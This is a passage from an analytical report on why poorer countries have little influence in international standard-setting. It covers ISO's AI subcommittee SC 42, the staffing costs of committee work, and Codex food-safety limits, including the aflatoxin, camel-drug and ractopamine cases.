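The hours in this example are assumptions. Suppose a small standards body wants only to keep its status as a participating member. In a year, each of its committees holds four ballots on late-stage drafts, three reviews of existing standards and eight smaller ballots, on matters such as proposals and committee drafts. A late-stage ballot takes 16 hours, which covers reading the text, consulting ministries and companies, and writing up the national position. A review takes six hours and a smaller ballot five. That makes 122 hours per committee. One official also attends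 the annual plenary, at a cost of eight working days, or 64 hours, including travel and preparation. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the totals for the median number of committees in each income group are:

| Committees | Ballots (hours) | Plenaries (hours) | Total (hours) | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (low income) | 366 | 192 | 558 | 0.3 |
| 5 (lower-middle income) | 610 | 320 | 930 | 0.6 |
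| 48 (upper-middle income) | 5,856 | 3,072 | 8,928 | 5.6 |
| 70 (high income) | 8,540 | 4,480 | 13,020 | 8.1 |

Almost any standards body has the staff time for three committees, while 70 would need a department. But these hours cover only voting and attending the plenary, and drafting takes much longer. An expert who gave one working group the nine hours a week that regular participants give to the internet's standards body would spend 414 hours over 46 weeks, more than twice the time needed for a committee's ballots and plenary together. With one such expert on each of its three committees, the low-income body would need 1,800 hours a year in total, slightly more than one full-time employee works, and each expert would have to know the subject.

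SC 42 is busier than the committees in the example. It had 61 active projects in September 2025. If each takes three years and goes through four ballots, members face about 81 ballots a year, or one every four or five days. At the same hours per ballot, voting would take up more than half of one person's year. Some documents skip a stage, so the actual load is somewhat lower. It may grow, though, because ISO now expects participating members of every committee that shares a joint working group to vote on the group's late-stage drafts, and SC 42 has six such groups. SC 42's leaders have surveyed national bodies about overlapping meetings and "call fatigue", so members with far more staff are apparently struggling too. JTC 1 as a whole has more than 500 standards in development, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025).

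### Why companies pay for most experts

ISO and IEC do not pay the people who write their standards. An older edition of the ISO/IEC directives lists travel and experts' time as part of the total cost of the work, separate from the Geneva offices, which members' dues support. Employers pay most of this cost, and do so when they expect a return. A company whose product already meets a new standard avoids a redesign that its competitors may need. Its staff also learn what a standard will require a year or two before everyone else. Part of one engineer's salary is a small expense compared with those gains.

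ISO's committee on water services, which began work in the early 2000s, is an example. Supporters promoted its standards partly as a way to improve water supply in poor countries. Morikawa and Morrison found that 26 of its 91 registered delegates were French, twice as many as from any other country, and that France was home to two of the world's largest private water companies. None of the developing countries that were participating members sent anyone to the first plenary. In AI, the American group that prepares the US position for SC 42 includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the *Artificial Intelligence* web page of INCITS, which runs the group.

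Countries with few such companies usually have to fund participation from the standards body's own budget, which is why the body's staff make up about half of low-income delegations, compared with 13 per cent of high-income ones. An official who follows several unrelated committees can vote and report home, but will find it hard to argue with a company's engineer about a test method. Standards bodies in high-income countries join committees mainly because industry asks them to, while those in low-income countries most often cite a national strategy (54 per cent) or a government decision (46 per cent).

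The effect is strongest in information technology, where low-income countries make up 1.4 per cent of ISO committee members, their lowest share in any of the 16 sectors the World Bank compared. High-income countries make up 86 per cent. Low-income countries have a larger share, 13 per cent, on the food and agriculture committees, where their farmers and exporters have an obvious stake.

Relying on company money also excludes people who use or live with a product, in rich and poor countries alike. In the environmental committee TC 207, non-governmental organisations supplied 3 per cent of participants, while consultants and certification firms, which earn money from the standards, supplied 18 per cent. But engineers who build a system know things about it that officials do not. ISO defends its reliance on experts by pointing to their practical experience, and a test method written by people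 who had never run the test would probably be worse.

### Who takes part in the AI committee

SC 42 writes standards on how to test AI systems, which matter here because capability thresholds depend on reliable tests. None of the projects in its 2025 plan sets such a threshold. The committee began work in 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and ISO lists its chair, Wael William Diab of the United States, as serving until the end of 2027.

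In September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating members and 26 observers. Its plan says a third of these, or about 25 of the 75, were developing countries. When the committee had 39 participating members, they included the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Egypt, India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe, as well as China. The plan says some observers have since become participating members.

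Fewer countries come to the meetings than belong to the committee. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries met in Singapore for the April 2026 plenary, so perhaps half of the members had someone there. The pattern is similar in the parent committee, JTC 1. The 25 participating members at its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo included five developing states (Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa), and Peru attended as an observer, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026).

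Developing states have enough votes to block a draft if they voted together. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it, so 25 members could block one, provided they gave technical reasons. But China, Rwanda and Ecuador have no obvious reason to vote alike, and a blocked draft goes back to the same working group for revision.

Developing states hold few of the drafting roles. The 2025 plan lists 15 convenors for SC 42's working groups and joint working groups. Two come from developing states: Ning Sun of China, who convenes the group on computational methods, and Avashlin Moodley of South Africa, who co-convenes the one on language processing. Moodley represents ISO's language and terminology committee, which shares that group, so China supplies the only convenor from a developing state who represents SC 42 itself. Ireland, with about five million people, supplies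 three. No other developing state appears among the past officers that JTC 1 listed in 2024. A project editor controls the wording of one standard and can have more effect on it than a convenor. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects. Britain had four, Germany and France two each, and China, India and Japan one each.

India has gone furthest among the developing states other than China. In 2020 it had one editor, who was responsible for a standard on big-data analytics that ISO and IEC published in 2022. By 2024 Indian experts were also leading projects on benchmarking AI systems, checking that they work as intended, removing personal details from training data, and guidance for generative AI. These projects appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*. The experts came from the Indian institutes of technology, from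 Indian companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, and from the Indian arms of Intel, ABB and Samsung. Employees of Intel India and ABB India led two of the new projects.

The list contains 86 registrations, and many are for the same people in several groups. BIS marked 33 of the registrations, or 38 per cent, for removal unless the person replied and began contributing, and several other people had asked to leave a group. A headcount of Indian experts taken that summer would have greatly overstated India's part in the drafting. SC 42's own figure of more than 800 experts may overstate participation in the same way.

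*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers this committee the most inclusive route to standards for the most advanced AI, citing the active involvement of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. It also argues that the process is slow and that most members lack deep expertise in AI because they are general standards organisations. The slowness is hard to dispute, since one working group's 2025 plan put a possible topic on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, at least five years away. The criticism about expertise fits countries whose standards bodies have to send their own officials much better than it fits rich countries, whose standards bodies can draw on the staff of Microsoft or Nvidia.

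### When adopting other countries' standards is enough

These figures don't prove that poorer states should join more committees. A standard screw thread does the same job everywhere, and a country that adopts it gets nearly all the benefit for the price of a copy. The hours spent on another committee could go to helping local firms meet existing standards. Standards bodies in low-income countries partly share this view. In the World Bank's survey, 69 per cent of them named cooperation with other countries as a main benefit of taking part, and 46 per cent named early knowledge of standards they might adopt. But 62 per cent also named influence over the content, compared with 83 per cent in high-income countries.

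Adopting a standard works less well where local conditions differ from those its drafters had in mind. The TBT Agreement lets a country depart from an international standard that would not suit its climate, geography or technology, but spotting the problem and defending the departure takes the same kind of specialist as drafting does. CEN-CENELEC's *Closing the Digital Standards Gap* adds that staying out of digital standards work can tie a country to particular technologies and leave it fewer policy choices. CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations with an interest in recommending participation, but the risk is real when equipment is costly to replace.

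AI standards include both kinds. SC 42's vocabulary standard costs little to adopt and is useful to everyone, and the committee asked ISO and IEC to make it free. A method for evaluating language systems is different because a test developed mainly in English could pass a system that works badly in Yoruba or Quechua. ISO/IEC 42001 raises the further problem of who checks compliance. National accreditation bodies approve the certification firms that audit companies against it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found that the accreditation bodies, the certification firms and the certified organisations were almost all in the global north, and that India's accreditation body had only recently begun to adapt its rules. A country that adopts the standard may therefore still have to buy every audit from abroad.

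A small standards body might sensibly join the one or two AI projects where its languages or conditions matter and adopt the standards from the rest. Twinning with a more experienced body could spread the cost. But someone would still have to follow all 61 projects closely enough to choose, and in 2024 the median low-income body sent only one delegate in total to its committees' plenaries.

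## Why do poorer states struggle to shape Codex food limits even when they attend?

More of the poorer states take part in Codex than in ISO. According to FAO, Codex's members are now 188 countries and the European Union. But many Codex texts set numerical limits, such as the most lead that rice may contain or the most pesticide that may remain on a mango. A delegate who speaks well and has a clear national position can win an argument about wording, but an argument about a number requires measurements. A scientific panel has usually finished its calculations, with whatever measurements it had, before the delegates meet.

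### How a limit passes through Codex

The Commission meets once a year to adopt texts that its committees have prepared. General subject committees handle matters common to many foods, such as contaminants, pesticide residues, hygiene and labelling. Commodity committees write standards for particular foods, such as fish or vegetable oils. Codex also has regional committees, and temporary task forces for single subjects.

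The procedure has eight steps, according to Traill and colleagues. At Step 1 the Commission approves the work and gives it to a committee. The committee or the Codex secretariat arranges a first draft (Step 2), members and observers comment on it in writing (Step 3), and the committee discusses the comments and may amend the draft (Step 4). At Step 5 the Commission decides whether the text can go forward. Steps 6 and 7 are a second round of comments and discussion, and at Step 8 the Commission adopts the standard. A text that is urgent or already has broad support can skip the second round.

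A state can comment twice in writing and speak twice in committee before the final decision. Between meetings, committees often hand a draft to an electronic working group. One or more countries chair the group, circulate a text, collect comments and write the next version.

The science comes from three panels that FAO and WHO run separately from the Commission. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) began in 1956 and now also covers contaminants and veterinary drug residues. The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) followed in 1963, and the Joint Meetings on Microbiological Risk Assessment (JEMRA), which deal with bacteria and other microbes, began in 2000. Codex calls the panels' work risk assessment and the committees' decisions risk management.

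Codex committees may weigh cost, trade and whether farmers can meet a limit. But Traill and colleagues thought the committees spent too much time reopening the expert panels' science, often to defend positions held for other reasons, and recommended sending scientific disagreements back to the panels. That makes it harder for a government to present a trade interest as a health concern. It also moves the scientific argument to panels where no government has a seat, so a state's influence there depends on its data and its scientists.

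### What the panels need to know

For an additive or a pesticide, the panel sets an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For a contaminant, which nobody adds on purpose, JECFA sets a tolerable intake where it can and otherwise estimates the risk. The panel then estimates people's intake by multiplying the concentration in each food by the amount they eat, adding up the foods and dividing by body weight. At the same concentration, an adult who eats 400 grams of maize a day takes in ten times as much of a maize toxin as an adult of the same weight who eats 40 grams.

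Toxicity results apply in much the same way everywhere, but concentrations in food and diets differ from place to place. WHO's GEMS/Food programme collects data on both. According to Slorach and colleagues, its databases hold average diets for groups of countries, the largest portions people eat in a day, and contamination results from national monitoring. A country that has never surveyed its own diet has to rely on the average for its group.

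In 2002 governments rated the panels' methods as sound but the geographic spread of their data as anywhere from adequate to very poor. Traill and colleagues found that the panels took too little account of national diets, particularly in Asia and the Pacific. For residue limits, information on how farmers use the chemicals existed for only a few developed countries. The evaluators thought groups of countries with similar diets and climates could share a dataset, so each country did not need its own.

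The panels also work years ahead of the committees. In 2002 JMPR could fully assess about ten pesticides a year, while some 250 that it had already approved were due for review every ten years. A new limit took four to eight years, and in the meantime farmers could not use the pesticide on crops for countries that enforced Codex limits. The cycle is still long. *Codex Alimentarius* (2026), a post about the Commission's July session on the law-firm blog Tomorrow's Food and Feed, explains that the priorities the pesticide committee was due to agree in September 2026 would set JMPR's work for 2027, and the resulting limits would reach the committee in 2028. A delegate who first takes an interest in 2028 will have missed the stage when new data could most easily have changed the limit.

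More panel members from developing countries would help only partly, because panels also need data from those countries. In 2002, experts from developing countries made up 37 per cent of JECFA's 24 experts on additives and contaminants, 41 per cent of its 17 experts on veterinary drugs, and 18 per cent of JEMRA's 99 experts. These shares are long out of date, since FAO and WHO planned to review the JECFA roster every four years. A scientist from Senegal may spot an unrealistic assumption about how farmers there store groundnuts. But if nobody has tested Senegalese groundnuts, the panel still has to base its calculations on other countries' results.

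### How a gap in the data moves a limit: an illustrative example

Codex sets limits for contaminants partly by looking at what producers can achieve. Under its 1995 general standard for contaminants, a limit should be as low as reasonably achievable. If the toxicology allows, it should be slightly above the levels normally found in food from producers who use good methods, so that trade can continue. In practice, the contaminants committee has often sought a level that would reject no more than about 5 per cent of samples. Under the same standard, the data should cover the main producing areas, although narrower coverage is enough if contamination is similar worldwide.

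The figures in this example are invented. Two regions grow the same nut. Region B is hotter and wetter than region A, so a toxin-producing mould is more common there. The committee has four candidate limits, in micrograms of toxin per kilogram of nuts, and picks the lowest that rejects no more than 5 per cent of all the samples it has.

| Candidate limit | Region A samples rejected | Region B samples rejected | All samples, if A sends 900 and B sends 100 | All samples, if each sends 500 |
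|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 40% | 7.6% | 22% |
| 10 | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| 15 | 1% | 16% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 0.8% | 4% |

If region B sends no samples, the committee sees only region A's results and sets the limit at 8, which would reject 40 per cent of region B's nuts. If region B sends 100 samples and region A sends 900, the limit would be 10 and region B would lose 30 per cent of its nuts. With 500 samples from each, the limit would be 20 and region B would lose 8 per cent.

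A few samples can change the result. If region B had sent 110 test results instead of 100, a limit of 10 would have rejected just over 5 per cent of the total, and the committee would have set the limit at 15 instead. Region B's losses would have fallen from 30 per cent to 16, with no change in the nuts or the people who eat them.

A real committee can avoid this by looking at each region's results separately, or by giving more weight to regions that export more. It also has to watch for countries that send samples only from their worst farms or only from their best. A higher limit also carries a health risk for region B, because people there eat the nuts too. If they eat a lot of them, JECFA may find that a limit of 20 would put their intake above the tolerable level, and the committee would have to choose between their health and the growers' income. That choice also depends on data from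 region B, this time on its diet.

### Milk and camels

It is hard to prove that missing data changed a real limit, because meeting reports do not record what absent samples would have shown. The case that Traill and colleagues examined most closely was a near miss involving aflatoxin M1, a toxin that cows pass into their milk after eating mouldy feed. Codex began work on a limit in 1990, and in 1991 the International Dairy Federation, which represents the dairy sector, proposed 0.05 micrograms per kilogram. Several countries said that a limit ten times higher, 0.5, would protect consumers well enough, but the committee sent the lower figure forward, and it remained the draft limit for most of the decade.

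In 1999 the Commission could not reach consensus on the lower limit and sent it back to the committee. The committee heard the same arguments in 2000 and asked JECFA to compare the two levels. JECFA reported that the difference in liver cancer risk was negligible. Some delegations added that producers in some regions could not meet the lower limit, and that adopting it might reduce the supply of milk in developing countries. In 2001 the Commission adopted 0.5, over the objections of the European Union.

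The countries that wanted the looser limit won, so the case does not show poorer states losing for lack of data. But their objections, which had no calculation to support them, were enough to block the lower limit in 1999 and not enough to get the looser one adopted. That happened only after JECFA had compared the risks, which nobody had asked it to do in the first ten years. Exporters to Europe still faced the stricter rule, because the EU said its consumers would not accept a level above its own.

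In a more recent example, missing data changed how Codex set limits for camels. In July 2026 the Commission adopted limits for ivermectin, which kills parasites, in the milk of camelids, the family that includes camels and llamas, and for several tetracycline antibiotics in their meat, organs and milk. Codex "extrapolated" these limits from ones based on a JECFA evaluation of other species. Drug companies presumably have little reason to pay for residue trials in camels, which are a small market.

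A borrowed limit is probably better for camel herders than none, since without one an importer can reject milk for any trace of a drug. But it will be wrong to the extent that camels break the drugs down faster or slower than cattle or sheep. Tomorrow's Food and Feed reports that Russia and Kazakhstan between them recorded reservations on these limits, without giving their reasons.

### What governments said in 2002

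Traill and colleagues investigated why poorer members had so little effect on texts like these. They visited 24 countries and the European Commission, and sent a questionnaire to 186 governments, of which 103 replied. The response rate was 54 per cent among low-income countries and 62 per cent among high-income ones. The governments that did not reply were probably less involved in Codex, so the survey may understate the problem.

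Of the low-income countries that replied, 96 per cent took part in Codex less than they thought desirable, as did 87 per cent of middle-income countries. Most members did not think the procedure was closed. When asked whether Codex allowed everyone a voice in decisions, they most often answered slightly on the "too much" side of the scale. But about nine in ten respondents from low-income countries, and the same share from high-income countries, rated the influence of poorer countries below the midpoint. Officials from rich countries, who had the least reason to say so, agreed that poorer members could speak but had little influence.

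Developing countries overwhelmingly blamed a lack of money and attached little importance to language, visas or a shortage of qualified staff. These answers may be skewed, because the questionnaire came from FAO and WHO, which could help with money, and few officials want to report that their colleagues are unqualified. But when asked about aid, two-thirds of low-income respondents gave the highest possible priority to help with risk analysis and data, compared with 56 per cent for help with attending meetings. The evaluators also thought that building national capacity was possibly more important than paying for travel, although they supported the trust fund that Codex was then setting up.

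The evaluators found that countries prepared unevenly at home. Two-thirds of those that answered the question had a national Codex committee to agree their positions, and the share was similar for rich and poor countries. The better committees in developing countries had also improved national food law. But some officials who handled Codex papers shared a computer or relied on a slow telephone line. Written comments from absent members were neglected, and governments and companies complained that others often produced theirs only at the meeting. A small delegation cannot consult its capital about a comment it first sees that morning. The evaluators proposed a strict deadline for written comments and a short format that someone could read aloud for an absent member.

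### Attendance, hosts and chairs since then

Developing members' attendance improved after the evaluation. Slorach and colleagues report that the share of developing members attending a typical general subject committee rose from 17 per cent in 2000–2003 to between 25 and 27 per cent in 2006–2008, while the industrialised share stayed between 60 and 70 per cent. In West Africa, attendance became more regular each year, with help from the trust fund. The gap was widest in the committees on meat hygiene and on milk, which drew between half and two-thirds of industrialised members but generally less than 15 per cent of developing ones. Both groups attended the fish committee relatively well.

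The study's consultants also visited ten countries in West Africa, East Africa and Latin America, and warned against treating developing countries as one group. Some large food exporters had already started new work in Codex and could often supply data to support their positions. Other countries would need many years of help before they could take an active part. Latin American countries coordinated their positions effectively on many issues, and African countries were starting to do so in smaller groups. Coordination lets one well-prepared delegation make a case for several countries, as the EU's members have long done.

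Hosting a committee is the most expensive way to gain influence in Codex. In 2000–2001 each session of a general subject committee cost its host about $135,000, plus nearly 16 months of staff time. In return, the host chooses the chair, and its officials spend years close to the subject. China has taken the most advantage of this. In 2002 the Netherlands hosted both the committee on pesticide residues and the one on additives and contaminants. By about 2010 China hosted the pesticide committee and a separate committee on additives, while Malaysia hosted the committee on fats and oils and Mexico the one on fresh fruit and vegetables. No low-income country hosted any of these.

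Holding single meetings in developing countries, with the usual host still in charge, is cheaper. Traill and colleagues found that this brought in delegates from neighbouring countries but lowered attendance from developing countries overall, presumably because flights between poorer regions are long and expensive. The researchers still favoured the practice because it made Codex better known in the country that held the meeting.

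In July 2026 two Codex committees needed hosts, and both went to high-income countries. Norway gave up the fish committee after 60 years, and Spain beat South Korea in a secret ballot to become its new host. South Korea took over the revived committee on processed fruit and vegetables. However, the Commission's chair, Allan Azegele, is Kenyan, and its three vice-chairs come from China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

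Chairing the Commission brings less control over the texts than chairing a committee, because the Commission rarely changes what reaches it. In July it adopted every standard as the committees had written it, despite objections from several developing states. Thailand said the new allergen-warning rules could become a trade barrier because they relied on tests that were mostly proprietary and hard to obtain. Cabo Verde thought the guidelines on labelling in emergencies were not ready and wanted them to leave out food for infants. The Philippines doubted that a single cut-off could suit every veterinary drug that accidentally gets into animal feed.

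Madagascar objected to the new vanilla standard, with Cameroon's support. Companies abroad process 80 per cent of Madagascar's vanilla beans, and it wanted labels to state where the vanilla grew as well as the country of origin. The standard makes stating the place of harvest optional. The labelling committee had agreed principles on this question and had worked out how they applied to saffron but not to vanilla. The Commission adopted the vanilla standard anyway and asked the spice committee to consider how the principles might apply. This gives Madagascar another hearing but does not change the text.

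Richer members did no better at this stage. The United States objected to three parts of the vanilla standard, and the EU objected to the list of cargoes that ships may carry before edible oil, but neither changed anything. The EU also failed to win approval for new work on foods from novel sources and production methods, partly because some members feared that it could create barriers against traditional foods. Objecting in the Commission seems to be a weak way to change a finished text, although it can stop new work from starting. The EU and the United States gain their advantage in the years before, when their officials sit in the working groups and the panels consider their data.

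### Does working by email help?

Work between meetings could in principle close part of that gap. Developing members rarely attend working groups that meet separately from their committee, but they need no airfare or visa to join a group that works by email. In the 2002 survey, 68 per cent of low-income respondents said that more use of email would not be a problem for them. Traill and colleagues wanted working groups to be electronic because extra meetings would have favoured states that could afford to send people.

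Working by email still requires somebody to read each draft, ask the ministries and laboratories, and reply before the deadline, usually several times for each text. A ministry with a toxicologist for each subject can do this for a dozen groups at once. An official who covers all of Codex alone has to fit the emails around food inspections and whatever else the minister wants that week. Delegates also told the evaluators that they valued learning from other countries' regulators, often outside the formal meeting, and email removes that opportunity. An official who has never met a group's chair may find it hard to tell which objections are worth pressing.

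Language is another obstacle. The EU chairs the working group on novel foods that the Commission set up in July, with India, Panama, the United Arab Emirates, Britain, the United States and Zambia as co-chairs. The group will work in every official Codex language except Chinese, but any online meetings will be in English only. A delegation from Senegal or Bolivia can send comments in French or Spanish, but may be unable to follow the discussion in which members settle the wording.

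Remote access has not obviously raised attendance at the Commission either. Delegates could join the July session by Zoom, and 119 countries attended, or 63 per cent of the membership. At least one session between 2001 and 2008, when delegates had to travel, had 130 or more members present. Attendance also varies with the agenda and the money available for travel, so one comparison proves little, but it suggests that airfare was not the only reason countries stayed away.

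Traill and colleagues proposed instead that hosts pay independent experts to contact members between meetings, find out why some disagreed, run small local workshops and then redraft. This would move part of the work from the poorer state to whoever drafts the text. It would also cost hosts far more than they were used to spending, since preparatory meetings and work between meetings together made up less than 4 per cent of the direct cost of a general committee's session.

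Data may be the most useful thing a state can contribute from home. It can submit a contaminant survey to WHO's database, and the panel can use the results whether or not the state later joins the discussion. The main obstacle is laboratory capacity. As a short-term measure, Slorach and colleagues recommended pairing countries that can collect food samples but have poor equipment with countries that can analyse them. The collecting country would still have to plan the survey properly, because results from one port or one harvest could mislead the panel as badly as having no results.

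## Is lack of capacity the cause, or do power and priorities explain more?

Poorer states have fewer specialists than rich ones in the IPCC, ISO and Codex, and less influence over the texts. That does not prove that the shortage of specialists causes the lack of influence. A country with a badly equipped laboratory usually also has a small market, few multinational companies and little history in the committees, and any of these could explain why its views rarely reach the page. Its government may also have decided that most of the subjects are not worth the effort. These explanations make different predictions:

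| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Too few experts and too little money | Influence grows when a state gains staff, data and time, even if its market stays small |
| Large markets and early movers dominate | Big economies and the first countries into a committee prevail, however many experts others send |
| Low stakes | Poorer states skip subjects that matter little to them and turn up for the rest |
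| Rules, language and networks favour insiders | Newcomers with money and experts still wait years for drafting roles |

A large market gives a state something to bargain with. Jones and Deere Birkbeck argue in *Manoeuvring at the Margins* that small states depend on trade more than any other group but have the weakest voice in trade rules, because their markets leave them little to offer. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has made a similar argument about the power of large markets over global regulation in general.

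In *The New Global Rulers: The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) put more weight on organisation at home. They find that American interests tend to prevail in private financial rules and European interests in product standards. The United States has money, experts and a huge market in both fields, so none of these can explain why it does better in one. They attribute the difference to how well domestic institutions spread information about new work and combine their industries' views into a single position. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, the book's chapter on ISO and IEC, adds that the procedures favour countries that get involved early, before anyone contests the draft. Büthe and Mattli compare rich economies, so their findings are a weaker guide to states that have no specialists to organise.

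### Do bigger delegations get more of what they want?

UN climate talks are a good place to test whether lack of capacity is the cause, because the UN publishes lists of who attended. But the talks are political negotiations among governments, so the results apply only partly to expert bodies.

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, compared what 58 countries wanted with what they got in the Cancún Agreements of December 2010. Weiler used interviews with delegates to place each country on eight issues, such as emission targets and money for adaptation, and scored it on each one:

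success = 100 × (1 − distance between the country's position and the outcome ÷ largest possible distance)

Suppose an issue runs from 0 to 100 and the agreement lands at 40. The largest possible distance from the agreement is 60, so a country that wanted 55 scores 75 and one that wanted 100 scores 0. A second version of the score gave more weight to the issues a country had spoken about most.

Weiler then estimated the effect of several factors at once. Delegation size had an effect when Weiler left out total GDP but almost none after allowing for it, which suggests that delegation size reflected the size of the economy. Other things being equal, the largest economy would score over 30 points more than the smallest, and the country most vulnerable to climate change about 16 points more than the least vulnerable.

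Weiler's results are evidence that extra delegates do not bring influence by themselves. They are weaker evidence against capacity in general, because GDP reflects both power and capacity. A large economy lets a state reward or threaten others, but it also pays for ministries, modelling teams and scientists who never travel to the talks. Weiler's method cannot separate these two effects.

The score also measures how close the result was to a country's position, not how much the country influenced it. A government that wanted a middling outcome would score well even if its delegates had done nothing. Weiler's strongest finding, that countries with extreme positions did badly, is partly built into the measure, since compromises tend to fall near the average. The United States had the second most extreme positions and one of the lowest scores. Weiler adds that the agreements were provisional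 and that a country that lost at Cancún may have received something in return elsewhere. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2020) instead used a survey of how satisfied delegates were with the outcomes of international negotiations, and found that satisfaction varied between individuals, states and organisations. But delegates may have been satisfied because they expected little, not because they had influence.

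Another difficulty is that governments choose how many people to send. Azerbaijan registered 1,130 people for the 2024 climate conference, which it hosted, while Nicaragua sent two, according to *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*. *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?*, which covers 1995 to 2015, found that countries sent larger delegations when they had more resources and a greater interest in fossil-fuel emissions, and smaller ones when the venue was far away. It found little evidence that vulnerable countries sent more people. This counts against the low-stakes explanation, which predicts that countries with the most to lose will send large delegations.

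The delegations of low-income and lower-middle-income countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, have grown considerably since the Paris conference of 2015. In *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations*, Martinez, Hansen and Olsen (2019) think this growth could make these countries' shared concerns more visible, but they treat delegation size as only one factor in success.

Very small teams do face a limit, because one committee of the UN General Assembly can hold three to five negotiations at once, and two people cannot cover them all. A single regression coefficient for delegation size can miss this threshold. Once a state can cover the meetings that matter to it, experience and continuity may count for more than numbers. Klöck and Castro (2022) examined when smaller and poorer countries try to compensate for small delegations by sending experienced negotiators, keeping the same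 people or adding delegates from outside government, and only the last of these would change a headcount.

### China's rise in ISO

China is the clearest case of a developing state that put resources into standards work and gained drafting roles. According to the United States Studies Centre, it held 373 ISO secretariats and convenorships in 2023, the third-highest total of any country, up from 21 in 1998. The number of ISO committees it participates in rose from 465 to 763 over roughly the past two decades.

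Almost everything else that might bring influence grew at the same time. China became the world's largest manufacturer and one of its largest economies. Its companies accumulated patents, and its scientists began to publish more science and engineering papers than those of any other country. The government offered companies tax credits or subsidies for the experts they sent and the proposals they made. Some companies, including Huawei, at first hired experienced Western participants to represent them, which suggests that they valued knowledge of the people and procedures. All four explanations predict that a country in this position would gain posts, so we can't use China's case to choose between them.

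Leadership posts in international standards bodies tend to rise with a country's patents and scientific papers, but China holds fewer than its output of either would suggest, while Germany holds more. SESEC reports that in 2021 China belonged to all 22 subcommittees of JTC 1, the ISO/IEC committee for information technology, but held none of the secretariats. Both findings fit the idea that established members keep an advantage.

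India had about as few ISO posts as China in the early 2000s. Its government made leadership in standards bodies an official aim in 2018, and by 2022 India ranked third in the world for science and engineering papers, with about 207,000. Yet in 2024 it held only 24 ISO secretariats and convenorships and no IEC secretariats. Researchers, a large economy and an official aim were not enough to win many posts within six years. India may have had fewer companies with a reason to pay engineers for long committee work, but this comparison cannot show whether that made the difference. India may still gain more posts, since China's also lagged behind its research output until about 2009.

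Joining more committees does not seem to be enough either. Iran added 149 committee memberships between 2017 and 2024, far more than any other country. But members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. Non-members other than China have held only about 4.5 per cent for the past decade.

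It is less clear that China's posts have changed the standards' content. A study that the US Congress ordered in 2021 surveyed American companies and concluded that participants with Chinese state backing had gained very little effective influence in ISO and IEC, despite being much more active. The finding is more credible because these companies compete with Chinese ones and had no obvious reason to play down the threat, but they may have missed changes in committees they did not attend.

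The same study found more Chinese influence in the telecoms standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. There, Chinese companies' share of written contributions rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021. Participants complained that dozens of poor proposals were swamping committees, and blamed weak procedures. China therefore had different effects under different rules, despite having much the same resources. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation that introduces a new database on ISO, concludes that political, economic and strategic factors drive standard-setting there.

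### The ractopamine vote

A Codex dispute over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner, shows how influence over a vote differs from influence over the science behind it. In 2004 the expert panel JECFA set an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight. It took the dose that had no effect on people's hearts in one study, 67 micrograms per kilogram, divided it by a safety factor of 50 and rounded down. It also recommended limits for pig and cattle tissue of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle and fat, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. The drug company Eli Lilly had carried out the pig residue studies.

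China had the technical capacity to produce its own evidence. It ran residue studies at laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing, partly on local breeds of pig, and presented the results to Codex in 2009. Its delegation was especially concerned about residues in lungs, stomachs and intestines, which many people in Asia eat. The Commission asked JECFA to reassess the issue. Five experts, two from France and one each from Germany, Britain and the United States, did so by electronic meeting between January and May 2010.

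The experts' review (FAO, 2010) accepted the Chinese data as valid despite some weaknesses in the methods. Using the data from Wuhan, where residues were highest, it estimated that a person on the panel's standard diet would take in about 31 micrograms a day, roughly half the acceptable level. The experts also simulated daily meals over an 80-year life. On the standard diet, intake exceeded the acceptable level on between 1 and 2 per cent of days. When 200 grams of kidney replaced the usual liver and kidney, it did so on about half of days. When 300 grams of lung replaced them instead, the estimated average intake exceeded the acceptable level using the data from two of the three laboratories.

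The panel kept its limits for muscle, liver, kidney and fat. It said that lung might need special measures and that international data on how much offal people eat were lacking. According to a meeting report extract published by the University of Reading, the WHO secretary to the panel told the Commission in 2011 that people generally eat lung in place of other meat and that the residues did not indicate a health concern.

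China's studies affected what the panel examined but did not change the four limits. This may be because the limits were sound and the new data were consistent with them. The timing cannot have helped, because JECFA had set the limits in 2004 and confirmed them in 2006. China also sent a fourth study in May 2010, too late for the panel to analyse fully. Most developing states had no studies of their own to submit.

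The EU had less effect on the assessment than China did. When the EU cited a review by its food safety agency in 2011, JECFA's secretariat pointed out that the agency had reviewed JECFA's published work without examining the raw data. The EU and China also reminded the Commission that together they produced about 70 per cent of the world's pork. Neither argument changed the limits, but together with other members' objections they helped to delay adoption. Members decided by 68 votes to 59, with nine abstentions, not to vote on the limits that year (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

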